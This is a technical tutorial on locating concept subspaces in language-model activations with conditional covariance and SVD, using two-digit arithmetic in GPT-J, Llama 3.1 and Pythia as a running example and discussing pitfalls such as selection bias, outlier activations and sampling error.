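# Finding Concept Subspaces in Language-Model Activations with Conditional Covariance and Low-Rank SVD

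## Activations, concepts and subspaces

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations, and much of the research on how these models work is about what those numbers represent. One approach is to look for a concept subspace, which is a few directions, out of thousands, along which the numbers change when a particular quantity, such as the last digit of a sum, changes.

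The basic method is to run the model on many inputs, group the resulting activation vectors by the value of a chosen quantity, average each group, and use singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of factoring a matrix, to find the directions in which the averages differ. Arithmetic suits this method well because a person can write down every intermediate quantity of a calculation beforehand.

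### What a transformer carries from layer to layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short numbers, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. Each vector then goes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there:

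vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer adds

*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) calls this running vector the residual stream, following a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model produces at one layer and one token position, though some papers use the word for the output of a single neuron. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studied arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, where each activation has 4,096 numbers. Llama has 32 layers, so a ten-token prompt produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

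Trained models appear to represent concepts as directions that combine several of the 4,096 coordinates, rather than giving each coordinate its own meaning. *Representational Capacity* (2026) illustrates the naive one-coordinate-per-concept picture with a three-coordinate model, in which (1, 0, 0) might stand for "cat". Trained models also appear to fit in more concepts than there are coordinates by making the directions nearly perpendicular instead of exactly so. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis, and it is why the search is for directions rather than single coordinates.

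### Concepts and the running example

A concept is a labelled variable with a set of possible values. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu et al., 2023) uses the grammatical number of an English verb, whose values are singular ("walks"), plural ("walk") and not applicable. In arithmetic, concepts include digits and carries. The experimenter picks the concept and supplies the labels, but doesn't give the labels to the model.

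The running example is 23 × 17 = 391, which Kumar and colleagues also use. The method taught in school starts with the units column, where 3 × 7 = 21 gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. In the tens column, 3 × 1 + 2 × 7 = 17, and adding the carry makes 19, which gives the digit 9 and a carry of 1. In the hundreds column, 2 × 1 plus the carry is 3. Most of what follows concerns the units column.

| Quantity | In 23 × 17 | Possible values |
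|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the first number | 3 | 0 to 9 |
| Units digit of the second number | 7 | 0 to 9 |
| Units partial product | 21 | 37 different values from 0 to 81 |
| Units carry | 2 | 0 to 8 |
| Units digit of the answer | 1 | 0 to 9 |

These quantities are related. A partial product of 21 determines both the carry and the answer digit, while an answer digit of 1 is consistent with three partial products (1, 21 and 81). So it is easy to mistake directions that vary with the partial product for directions that vary with the answer digit.

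A language model may not multiply the way schoolchildren do, so the labels are a guess about which variables matter. A slightly wrong guess can hide a variable that the model does represent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers used the model's activations to predict whether a stone was black or white, with 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy reached 99%.

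### Subspaces, bases and projection

Suppose a model's activations had only three coordinates, so that each activation was a point in ordinary space. A subspace would then be a line or plane through the origin, the origin alone, or the whole space. In general, a subspace is the span of some vectors, meaning every point you can reach by scaling those vectors and adding them. Its dimension, or rank, is the number of independent directions in it.

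The handiest description of a subspace is an orthonormal basis: vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, that span it. Take

b₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and b₂ = (0, 0, 1).

These two span a plane. Now let the activation be h = (3, 1, 2). The projection of h onto the plane is the point of the plane closest to h. To get it, multiply h with each basis vector (coordinate by coordinate, then sum) and use the results as weights:

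h·b₁ = (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and h·b₂ = 2

projection = 2.83 b₁ + 2 b₂ = (2, 2, 2)

The remainder is (3, 1, 2) − (2, 2, 2) = (1, −1, 0), which is at right angles to the plane. If the plane were the subspace of some concept, the numbers 2.83 and 2 would contain the activation's information about that concept, and the remainder would contain everything else. The squared lengths of the projection and the remainder, 12 and 2, add up to 14, the squared length of h, so we can calculate what share of an activation's squared length lies inside a subspace.

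A matrix can do all of this in one step. If the basis vectors are the columns of B, then P = BBᵀ projects any vector onto the subspace, and I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the remainder. In the example, P has the rows (½, ½, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. In a real model B has 4,096 rows and perhaps nine columns, but the formulas are the same.

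A subspace has many orthonormal bases. For example, rotating b₁ and b₂ within their plane doesn't change P. So it is usually safer to attach meaning to the subspace than to any single basis vector.

### Covariance, principal components and SVD

The variance of a coordinate is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A covariance matrix C collects all of these numbers, with the variances on its diagonal. If X is a matrix with one activation per row, N rows in all, and the mean activation has already been subtracted from each row, then

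C = XᵀX / N.

In an example from *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) drew 800 random two-coordinate points from a distribution whose covariance matrix has the rows (0.9, −0.8) and (−0.8, 3.5). The sample's covariance matrix was close to that, with rows of about (0.95, −0.88) and (−0.88, 3.43).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. For Feucht's distribution, the first direction is about (0.27, −0.96). It accounts for 3.73 of the total variance of 4.4, or 85%.

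To see where such directions come from, take any vector v of length 1. The variance of the data along v is vᵀCv. Because C is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, q₂, and so on, which are vectors that C stretches without turning. Call the stretching factors λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the eigenvalues. Then

vᵀCv = λ₁(v·q₁)² + λ₂(v·q₂)² + …

The squared terms in brackets sum to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It can't be larger than λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when v = q₁. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The same argument gives the remaining components in order.

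SVD gets to the same place without forming C. It writes any matrix as X = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values. Put this into the formula for C. Since UᵀU = I, the U's cancel:

C = XᵀX / N = VΣUᵀUΣVᵀ / N = V(Σ²/N)Vᵀ

This is an eigendecomposition of C, so the columns of V, the right singular vectors of the centred data, are the principal components, and the variance along the j-th is σⱼ²/N. If the data are not centred and their mean is large, the first direction will mostly point along the mean.

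One can also apply SVD to C itself. The singular values are then already variances and need no squaring. It is easy to mix up the two conventions and misreport how dominant the first direction is.

PCA alone isn't enough to find a concept, because it doesn't use labels. If the activations for multiplication problems vary a lot with the size of the answer and only a little with its last digit, the leading components will follow size. The solution is to group the activations by label, separate the variance between the groups' averages from the variance within the groups, and decompose only the between-group variance, which follows the concept.

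### The linear subspace hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that everything a model's activations contain about a concept lies in some linear subspace. In practice people hope for a small one. For Guerner and colleagues, an ideal subspace meets several conditions, including that projecting onto it keeps all the information about the concept's value and projecting onto the remainder leaves none. They set its dimension at one less than the number of values, which would be nine for a digit. The method above also finds at most nine dimensions for a digit, because ten averages with their overall mean subtracted have at most nine independent directions.

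Guerner and colleagues credit the hypothesis to a 2016 paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, who worked with word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word one fixed vector. The embeddings came from Google News articles and had 300 numbers per word. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and ran PCA on the ten differences. The differences weren't parallel, partly because words can have several meanings ("grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation"). But one direction explained most of their variance, whereas with ten random vectors the variance explained by each successive direction fell gradually.

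Their general procedure subtracts the mean of each pair from both of its word vectors, which removes what words like "she" and "he" share, and then applies SVD to the covariance of what is left. This reverses the grouping in the recipe above, since each group here holds words that differ in gender but agree in most other respects.

The more common term today is the linear representation hypothesis, which usually concerns single directions. According to Lee and colleagues, its popularity goes back to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and the number of new papers using the phrase rose from 2 that year to 447 in 2025. The term is used loosely, though. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines it in terms of subspaces and credits it to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio.

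One reason to expect networks to represent information linearly is that many of their steps are just a matrix multiplication plus a constant, which can handle information along straight directions with little distortion (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). But networks also contain non-linear steps, so there is no reason to assume in advance that the representation must be linear, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* notes.

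There are exceptions, some more serious than others. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle doesn't fit in a single direction but does fit in a plane, and Engels and colleagues say that their circles lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The result therefore counts against "one concept, one direction" but is consistent with representing a concept as a subspace.

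*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the view that networks store concepts in linear subspaces. The paper trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in their state, stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, like the layers of an onion, so any direction cuts through several layers. Swapping tokens by replacing a linear subspace for each position worked 0% of the time in these networks, while swapping by magnitude worked 83% and 87% of the time. In networks with 512 or 1,024 numbers, the linear swap worked 91% and 100% of the time, so the small networks may have used non-linear storage partly because they lacked room.

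The meaning of a direction can also change with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the model Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers. They then gave the model a scripted conversation about its own consciousness. Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were along this direction, but true and false answers to questions on the conversation's topic switched sides. Arithmetic with one fixed prompt is less susceptible to this problem, but the results may not hold for other prompts.

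A concept that has a good subspace may have more than one. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used two standard methods to estimate a gender subspace in the language model BERT. A classifier could recover gender from either subspace as well as from the full activations. But one of the subspaces left a lot of gender information outside it, so it can't have been the only subspace that contained gender information.

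Lee and colleagues argue that the claim "some concepts are linear" is too vague to refute, and that a testable version has to specify the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. That approach seems right here. For example, an experiment can determine whether the answer digit has a linear subspace at layer 16 of Llama on two-digit multiplication, and the answer may differ at layer 24.

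### Uses, and the order of work

A person with such a subspace can read a variable from a few numbers instead of 4,096. They can also remove the variable by keeping only the remainder, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did to take gender out of words like "receptionist", or change it by swapping in the projection from another problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three meanings of "linear representation" along similar lines: a shared subspace, something one can measure, and something one can change. They prove that the three are connected by a suitable definition of angle and length, but Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the last layer. In other layers, being able to read a variable doesn't show that the model uses it. Guerner and colleagues could steer two models' choice between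 singular and plural verbs with a one-dimensional subspace, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

The work goes in this order:

1. Collect activations from many problems at a fixed layer and token.
2. Group them by the value of the concept and measure how the averages differ.
3. Hold other variables fixed, so that the partial product doesn't pass for the answer digit.
4. Decide whether to whiten the data, which means rescaling it so that a chosen covariance is the same in every direction.
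5. Compute the SVD, either exactly or with a cheaper randomised approximation.
6. Decide how many directions to keep.
7. Look at how the values lie inside the subspace, for example along a line or around a circle.
8. Intervene on the subspace and see whether the model's answer changes.

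## Collecting the activations

Before decomposing a matrix, researchers have to choose which problems to give the model, which vectors to record and which of those to discard. These choices limit what researchers can find in later steps, and some can produce directions that seem to represent a concept but don't.

In the worked example, Kumar and colleagues recorded the residual stream at five layers in each of their three models. They used 51 concepts for two-digit addition and 57 for multiplication. At four bytes per number, storing 4,096 numbers from each of the five layers for 10,000 additions takes only about 0.8 gigabytes per model.

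### The prompt

The addition prompt is "Output ONLY a number. 23+17=", and the multiplication prompt replaces the plus sign with an asterisk. Without the instruction, GPT-J and Pythia often continued with more text or punctuation. The instruction seems to improve accuracy a lot. With it, GPT-J got 84% of the additions right and Pythia 77%. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai et al., 2025) gave the same models bare prompts like "23+17=" on almost the same additions, and they got 56% and 58% right, though other differences between the experiments may explain part of the gap.

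Ending each prompt on the equals sign gives every problem the same final token and puts the answer directly after it. The whole answer must be one token, because otherwise the model is predicting only the first piece of it. Every integer is a single token up to 520 in GPT-J, 999 in Llama and 530 in Pythia. All 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 are therefore single tokens in all three models, but only 3,023 of the products are. Some model families, including Qwen and Gemma, split numbers into separate digits, so the design doesn't work for them without changes.

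### Token position and layer

In these models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The final token's vector is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to make its prediction.

Good experimental evidence supports looking there. Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the tokens in Llama 3 8B from exchanging information about the specific problem for the first 15 layers, then let only the final token read from the others for two layers. On sums of three numbers, this restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. The result is weaker for two numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the version Kumar and colleagues used, the restricted model correctly answered 77% of the additions that the full model got right, and only 50% of the multiplications. Some of the multiplication may therefore happen at other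 tokens or over more layers. In GPT-J and Pythia, the transfer to the final token starts earlier and takes seven or eight layers.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, copied the final token's activation from one three-digit addition problem into another and checked whether the model then gave the first problem's answer. Llama 3 8B never did when the copy was made at layer 16 or earlier, and always did from layer 17 on. Copying the activations of all the other tokens gave almost exactly the opposite result. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, trained linear classifiers on the activations at every layer and token of the same model. The answer first became reliably decodable at the final token, at a consistent layer whether the problem was written in symbols, in Python code or as a word problem.

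An analysis of the final token at layer 8 of Llama is therefore unlikely to find the answer digit. Even past the middle of the model, the best layer depends on the concept. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) could read carries and whole sums from Llama 3 8B Instruct with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19, but could read the individual digits of the sum with high, stable accuracy only around layer 28.

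Kumar and colleagues chose layers at similar relative depths: 4, 8, 14, 20 and 24 of the 28 in GPT-J, and 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 of the 32 in Llama and Pythia. When they later intervened on the subspaces, the effect was usually largest at the middle layer and close to zero at layer 4.

Layer numbering and padding can easily cause small mistakes. Some papers count layers from zero and others from one, so "layer 16" of Llama can refer to a layer before or after the switch that Yan found. When prompts of different lengths run in the same batch, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If the padding is on the right, the last position may hold padding instead of the equals sign. Kumar and colleagues pad on the left.

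### Which problems to keep

Kumar and colleagues analyse only the problems that a model answers correctly:

| Model | Correct additions, of 10,000 | Correct multiplications, of 3,023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 8,415 (84.2%) | 2,751 (91.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9,963 (99.6%) | 2,927 (96.8%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 7,718 (77.2%) | 2,757 (91.2%) |

The reason to keep only correct answers is that if Pythia answers 23 + 17 with 41, the label "units digit 0" may not describe anything in its activation. Naganna and colleagues also keep only correct answers, to isolate the parts of the model responsible for successful arithmetic.

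The trouble is that a filter on the outcome can create correlations between variables that were unrelated before. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) analyses this for a different problem, namely whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, but the algebra is general. Let C be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be any property of a problem. Then

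mean of f over correct problems − mean of f over all problems = Cov(f, C) / P(C = 1)

This follows because the mean over correct problems is E[fC] / P(C = 1), and the covariance is E[fC] − E[f]P(C = 1).

Over all 10,000 additions, the units digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time, as do the tens digits, and the two events are independent. Suppose a model gets 40% of problems right when both happen and 80% right otherwise. Among its correct answers, the tens digits add up to 10 or more in 45% of the problems without a units carry, but in only 29% of the problems with one. The average activations for "carry" and "no carry" in these problems would then differ partly because of the tens digits, and some directions that belong to the tens digits' sum would seem to belong to the units carry.

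How much this matters depends on how many problems the filter removes. Llama gets only 37 additions wrong, which can hardly affect an average over about a thousand problems per digit, but Pythia gets 2,282 wrong. Tabulating pairs of labels before and after the filter would reveal any new imbalance, which a design that holds other variables fixed can correct.

The single-token rule also selects problems by their answer, and for multiplication it keeps only 3,023 of the 10,000 pairs. If the first number is 90, the second can be at most 11, because Llama splits numbers above 999 into several tokens. The two numbers are therefore no longer independent, as they were over all the pairs. The rule also favours easy problems, since 199 of the remaining pairs (6.6%) have zero as a factor, compared with 2% of all pairs.

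### How many problems per value

An average over a few activations is noisy, especially in 4,096 dimensions. If the activations for one value have variance S summed over all coordinates, the average of n independent examples has an expected squared distance of S/n from the true mean. With a variance of 1 in each coordinate and 30 examples, the typical distance is √(4,096/30) ≈ 11.7. The true difference between the means for two values can easily be smaller than that, although it is concentrated in a few directions while the noise is spread across many.

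Kumar and colleagues drop every value with fewer than 30 correctly answered problems, since smaller groups give unstable covariance estimates. Thirty is still low, because the covariance matrix of 30 activations has rank at most 29 and so provides no information about most directions of the full space.

This floor excludes many values of the sum of two numbers. The sum can take 199 values, from 0 to 198, but only one pair of numbers adds up to 0, while a hundred pairs add up to 99. Sums from 0 to 28 and from 170 to 198 each have fewer than 30 pairs, so even a perfect model would lose 58 values. Those 58 values make up 29% of the possible sums but only 8.7% of the problems. The actual loss is 58 to 78 values, depending on the model. The resulting subspace covers at best the sums from 29 to 169, so it can't show how the model represents very small or very large ones.

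A floor of 20 would have removed 39 to 54 values, and a floor of 50 would have removed 98 to 125. In multiplication, the units partial product loses 3 or 4 of its 37 values. The units carry loses the value 8, which only occurs when both numbers end in 9. The 10,000 multiplications include 100 such pairs, but only 8 to 14 remain after the single-token rule and the check for correctness. Most other core concepts, including the answer digit, keep every value.

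The remaining values can still have very uneven numbers of problems. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 27 give a product ending in 0 and only 4 give one ending in 1, as in 23 × 17. Kumar and colleagues flag a concept when its most common value has more than three times as many problems as its rarest, but they keep it in the analysis. The alternative is to build a balanced set, as Yan did in the 2025 paper, using 400 problems for each sum. But balancing one variable can unbalance others, so the labels are worth tabulating again afterwards.

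It also helps to set aside some problems for testing at this stage. Naganna and colleagues used 100 correctly solved prompts to estimate their quantities and another 100 for their interventions.

### Very large values

In most trained transformers, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, mentions coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates hundreds or thousands of times the typical size.

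Such a coordinate can dominate a covariance matrix, because variance grows with the square of the scale. If one coordinate has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the other 4,095, it accounts for 71% of the total variance. Its averages are also 100 times noisier, so chance differences between groups may appear as the leading direction of a concept. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal components can explain 50 to 90% of the variance in models with very large activations, whereas in Llama 3 8B it takes hundreds.

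One way to detect the problem is the participation ratio, which Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use to measure how evenly variance is spread. Without their scaling factor it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It equals 4,096 if all directions have the same variance, and it is about 2 in the example with one large coordinate.

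The choice of token already avoids much of this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the extreme values occur almost only at the first token and at delimiters such as periods and newlines. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the vocabulary produces them when placed first. Using an equals sign at the end of the prompt should therefore be fairly safe, but averaging over all tokens would not be. The extreme values are also nearly the same from prompt to prompt, so subtracting the mean removes most of them if every activation comes from the same position. Other coordinates are extreme for most inputs, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that these are most common in the last layer, which is another reason to use an earlier one.

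Kumar and colleagues repeat the analysis with every activation x replaced by x/‖x‖, which has length 1, because activation lengths vary widely. Over the five layers, the average length grows by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Rescaling also stops a few long activations from dominating. *OffQ* (2026), a paper about compressing models, gives indirect evidence of this. Its method was meant to find the outlier direction, but after rescaling, the many ordinary tokens pulled the leading component away from that direction.

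Rescaling discards anything a model stores in the length, as it would in the small recurrent networks that kept tokens at different orders of magnitude. This may not be a big loss in Llama, because each attention or feed-forward part rescales its input in much the same way before using it. A bigger worry is an activation that contains an extreme value. With 4,096 coordinates of size 1, the length is 64. Changing one coordinate to 1,000 raises the length to about 1,002, so rescaling leaves all the others roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary activation. Rescaling therefore limits the influence of such an example, but it also shrinks any information about the concept in the other coordinates.

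### The direction of the answer token

The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector and a stored vector for that token, called the token's unembedding direction. As the layers prepare this output, activations for 23 × 17 may shift towards the unembedding direction for "391". The average activations for different answer digits would then differ because the output tokens differ, and this difference could be mistaken for a step in the calculation.

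The logit lens applies the unembedding to an earlier layer to show the output forming. In Yan's 2025 experiment, the correct sum first ranked highest between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. So layers 24 and 28, the two latest that Kumar and colleagues read in Llama, are probably affected.

The overlap may be modest, however. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Guda reports that the predicted token's direction lies on average 84 to 87° from the directions in which activations vary most. The angle shrinks somewhat near the last layer but stays far from zero. Two random directions in a space this large would typically be within about a degree of 90°, so there is some alignment, but not much. Even this small overlap could matter for a concept that accounts for only a small part of the variance.

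Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along its answer's unembedding direction w:

x − (x·w / w·w) w

This can remove part of the concept too. If the directions for "391", "41" and "201" share a component that reflects their last digit, the subtraction removes some of it. The preprocessing also depends on the label, because problems with different answers lose different directions, and that could itself create differences between groups. Removing the same directions from every activation would avoid this dependence, but with 199 possible sums it could mean removing up to 199 directions, and probably much of the information about the answer digit with them.

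In the unaltered data, 479 combinations of model, layer and concept could be judged on whether the shape found belonged to the concept. Rescaling the activations to unit length left 474, while removing the answer's direction left 377. The drop to 377 could mean that about a fifth of the results depended on the output token, or that the subtraction damaged real structure. Where the concept is already readable at an earlier layer, such as the carry at layer 19 of Llama, using that layer avoids most of the problem without altering the activations.

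## Grouping activations by the value of the concept

The next step splits the variance of the labeled activations into a part explained by the concept and a part that isn't.

### Splitting the covariance in two

Let x be an activation and y the value of the concept, such as the answer digit. Write μ for the mean of all N activations, and μᵥ for the centroid of value v, which is the mean of the Nᵥ activations that have that value. The path from the overall mean to any activation has two steps:

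x − μ = (μᵥ − μ) + (x − μᵥ)

The first step goes from the overall mean to the centroid, and the second goes from the centroid to the activation. To turn this into covariances, multiply each side by its own transpose and average over all the activations. The cross terms vanish, because the second step averages to zero within every group. The result is the law of total covariance:

Cov(x) = Cov(E[x|y]) + E[Cov(x|y)]

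E[x|y] is the centroid of the group with value y. The first term is therefore the between-value covariance, which is the covariance of the centroids, weighted by the number of examples in each group. The second term is the within-value covariance, which is the average of the groups' own covariances, with the same weights.

For example, a single coordinate might have the values 1 and 3 on two problems without a carry, and 7 and 9 on two problems with a carry. The centroids are 2 and 8 and the overall mean is 5, so the between-value variance is 3² = 9. Each number lies 1 away from its centroid, so the within-value variance is 1. The total variance is 10.

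Strictly, "conditional covariance" means Cov(x|y), the covariance among examples that share a value, which belongs to the second term. But people often use the phrase for the first term too, the covariance of the centroids, because centroids are conditional means. Readers who see the phrase in a paper or code therefore have to check which term the paper or code decomposes.

### The matrix of centroids

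The between-value covariance of a model with 4,096 coordinates has almost 17 million entries, but there is no need to compute it. Kumar and colleagues instead build a small matrix C with one row per value:

row v of C = √(Nᵥ/N) (μᵥ − μ)ᵀ

For a digit, C has 10 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying C by its transpose gives back the between-value covariance, because each square root appears twice:

CᵀC = Σᵥ (Nᵥ/N)(μᵥ − μ)(μᵥ − μ)ᵀ = Cov(E[x|y])

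The SVD of C is C = UΣQᵀ, where the columns of Q are the right singular vectors. We use Q because V already denotes the number of values. Since CᵀC = QΣ²Qᵀ, the columns of Q are the eigenvectors of the between-value covariance, and the squared singular values are the variances along these directions. We don't divide by N again because the weights already include it.

A concept with V values has at most V − 1 such directions, because any one row of C can be computed from the others. Multiplying each row by its weight √(Nᵥ/N) and adding up the rows gives Σᵥ (Nᵥ/N)μᵥ − μ, which is zero because the weighted average of the centroids is the overall mean. The last singular value is therefore zero apart from rounding. A digit has at most nine directions. The carry in addition is either 0 or 1, so it has one direction, the difference between the two centroids.

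The true number can be smaller. Ten centroids along a line need one direction, and ten around a circle need two. In real data, noise moves every centroid slightly off the line or circle, so all nine singular values are positive and a statistical test is needed to choose which ones to keep.

The rows cancel only if μ is the mean of the same problems used to compute the centroids. If an experimenter drops the rare values but keeps the old overall mean, the rows no longer cancel, and C may have an extra direction that reflects the difference between the kept and dropped problems.

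The centred centroids span the same subspace with or without the weights, so the weights affect the result only when fewer than V − 1 directions are kept. They change the order of the directions, and so which ones are selected. In multiplication, for example, far more products end in 0 than in 1, so weighting gives the centroid for 0 more influence on the leading directions. This makes sense because that centroid is also less noisy. Without weights, every digit counts equally, including those with badly estimated centroids.

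### A worked example

Suppose that each activation has three coordinates and the concept y is −1 or +1, equally often. The first coordinate contains a nuisance variable, such as the size of the answer, which is unrelated to y and has a variance of 100. The second contains 2y. Every coordinate also has independent noise of variance 1, and the third contains only this noise.

| Coordinate | Between-value variance | Within-value variance | Total variance |
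|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (nuisance) | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| x₂ (concept) | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| x₃ (noise) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

PCA uses only the last column. Its first component is x₁, which accounts for 101/107, or 94%, of the variance. The concept contributes 4/107, or less than 4%.

Grouping by y gives the centroids (0, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with an overall mean of zero. Each group has half the examples, so

C has the rows (0, −√2, 0) and (0, √2, 0)

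and CᵀC has a 4 in the x₂ position and zeros elsewhere. The only non-zero singular value is 2, and its right singular vector is (0, 1, 0). The method has found the concept's direction exactly, even though the nuisance has 25 times the concept's variance.

The problem seems minor in this example because PCA would have found x₂ as its second component. But a language model may have hundreds of nuisance variables that vary more than the concept does, and PCA doesn't indicate which component belongs to which variable.

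### Sampling error

The example used exact means. With a finite sample, the nuisance doesn't average out completely, and some of it ends up in the estimated direction.

With 50 examples per value, the measured difference between the two centroids along x₁ has a standard deviation of √(101/50 + 101/50) ≈ 2.0, although the true difference is zero. The true difference along x₂ is 4, so an error of one standard deviation along x₁ tilts the estimated direction towards x₁ by about 27°, the angle whose tangent is 2.0/4. With 5,000 examples per value, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the tilt to about 3°.

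There is also a formula for how much of the within-value covariance leaks into the estimate. If the within-value covariance is the same for every value, then on average

estimated between-value covariance = true one + (V − 1)/N × within-value covariance

For a digit and 10,000 additions, the leak is 9/10,000, or 0.09%. To look as important as the concept, a nuisance would need about 1,100 times the variance that the concept adds. But the very large coordinates found in most language models can have 10,000 times the variance of the others. If an ordinary coordinate has a within-value variance of 1, such a coordinate would add about 9 to the estimated between-value covariance by chance, more than the 4 that the concept adds in the example.

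Many small errors can also add up. Suppose we replace the nuisance with 4,096 ordinary coordinates, each with noise of variance 1, and have 1,000 examples per value, roughly what the additions provide for each answer digit. The chance differences between two centroids then have a combined length of about √(4,096 × 2/1,000) ≈ 2.9. With a true difference of 4, they tilt the estimated direction by about 36°. Its cosine with the true direction is then about 0.81, so the estimate is usable but far from exact.

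### Can variance alone find a concept?

Labels take work to produce, and PCA can find the directions of largest variance without them. Naowarat and colleagues leave PCA out of their comparison of methods because it can't target a concept chosen in advance. The evidence is mixed on how often the directions it finds contain the concept anyway.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives a clear example of a concept that PCA doesn't reveal. A model was fine-tuned on one dataset and then on a second, and a linear classifier could identify from the model's activations which dataset a test example was related to. But at layer 13 of 16, the two groups of activations overlapped completely along the first two principal components, and the first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance. Someone looking at the usual two-dimensional PCA plot would have concluded that the model didn't represent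 the difference.

The unlabelled approach can return little structure. In a LessWrong post, *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) applied SVD to the activations of Llama 3 8B from every layer and token of one short text about the meaning of life. tailcalled then restricted what each layer adds to the residual stream to the first n directions, and raised n until the model assigned the text as high a probability as it did without the restriction. This took 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. The subspaces for four different texts overlapped about as much as randomly chosen subspaces of the same sizes would. Across 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction was in the subspaces of about half the texts.

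tailcalled describes this as "kind of a null result" and notes that mixing all the layers together may have hidden something. It was also a few days' work, and the target was everything a text needs, which is much broader than one concept. So it is weak evidence about digits. It does show that ordering directions by size can leave someone with nearly half the space and no idea what any of it means.

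Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) ran the broadest study, *Concepts Whisper*, which covers 17 models and 27 concepts such as verb forms. For each concept, they took pairs of words and averaged the differences between the two words' activations. They then measured whether the resulting direction lay mostly along high-variance or low-variance directions. In all 17 models it leaned towards low variance, with an average score of −0.28. A score of zero would mean that the direction's squared length is distributed in proportion to the variance.

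That number overstates the effect, because random directions also score between −0.16 and −0.28. A random direction has about the same share of its squared length along every eigenvector, while the variance is concentrated in the first few. Concept directions leaned further towards low variance than matched random directions in 13 of the 17 models, and by 0.08 on average across all 17. The four exceptions include both sizes of Llama 3.2, a close relative of the Llama 3.1 used in the arithmetic experiments. Acharya and colleagues measured the variance of the unembedding directions, whereas PCA would use the covariance of the activations here. Their result makes it plausible that PCA misses concepts, but it doesn't test this directly.

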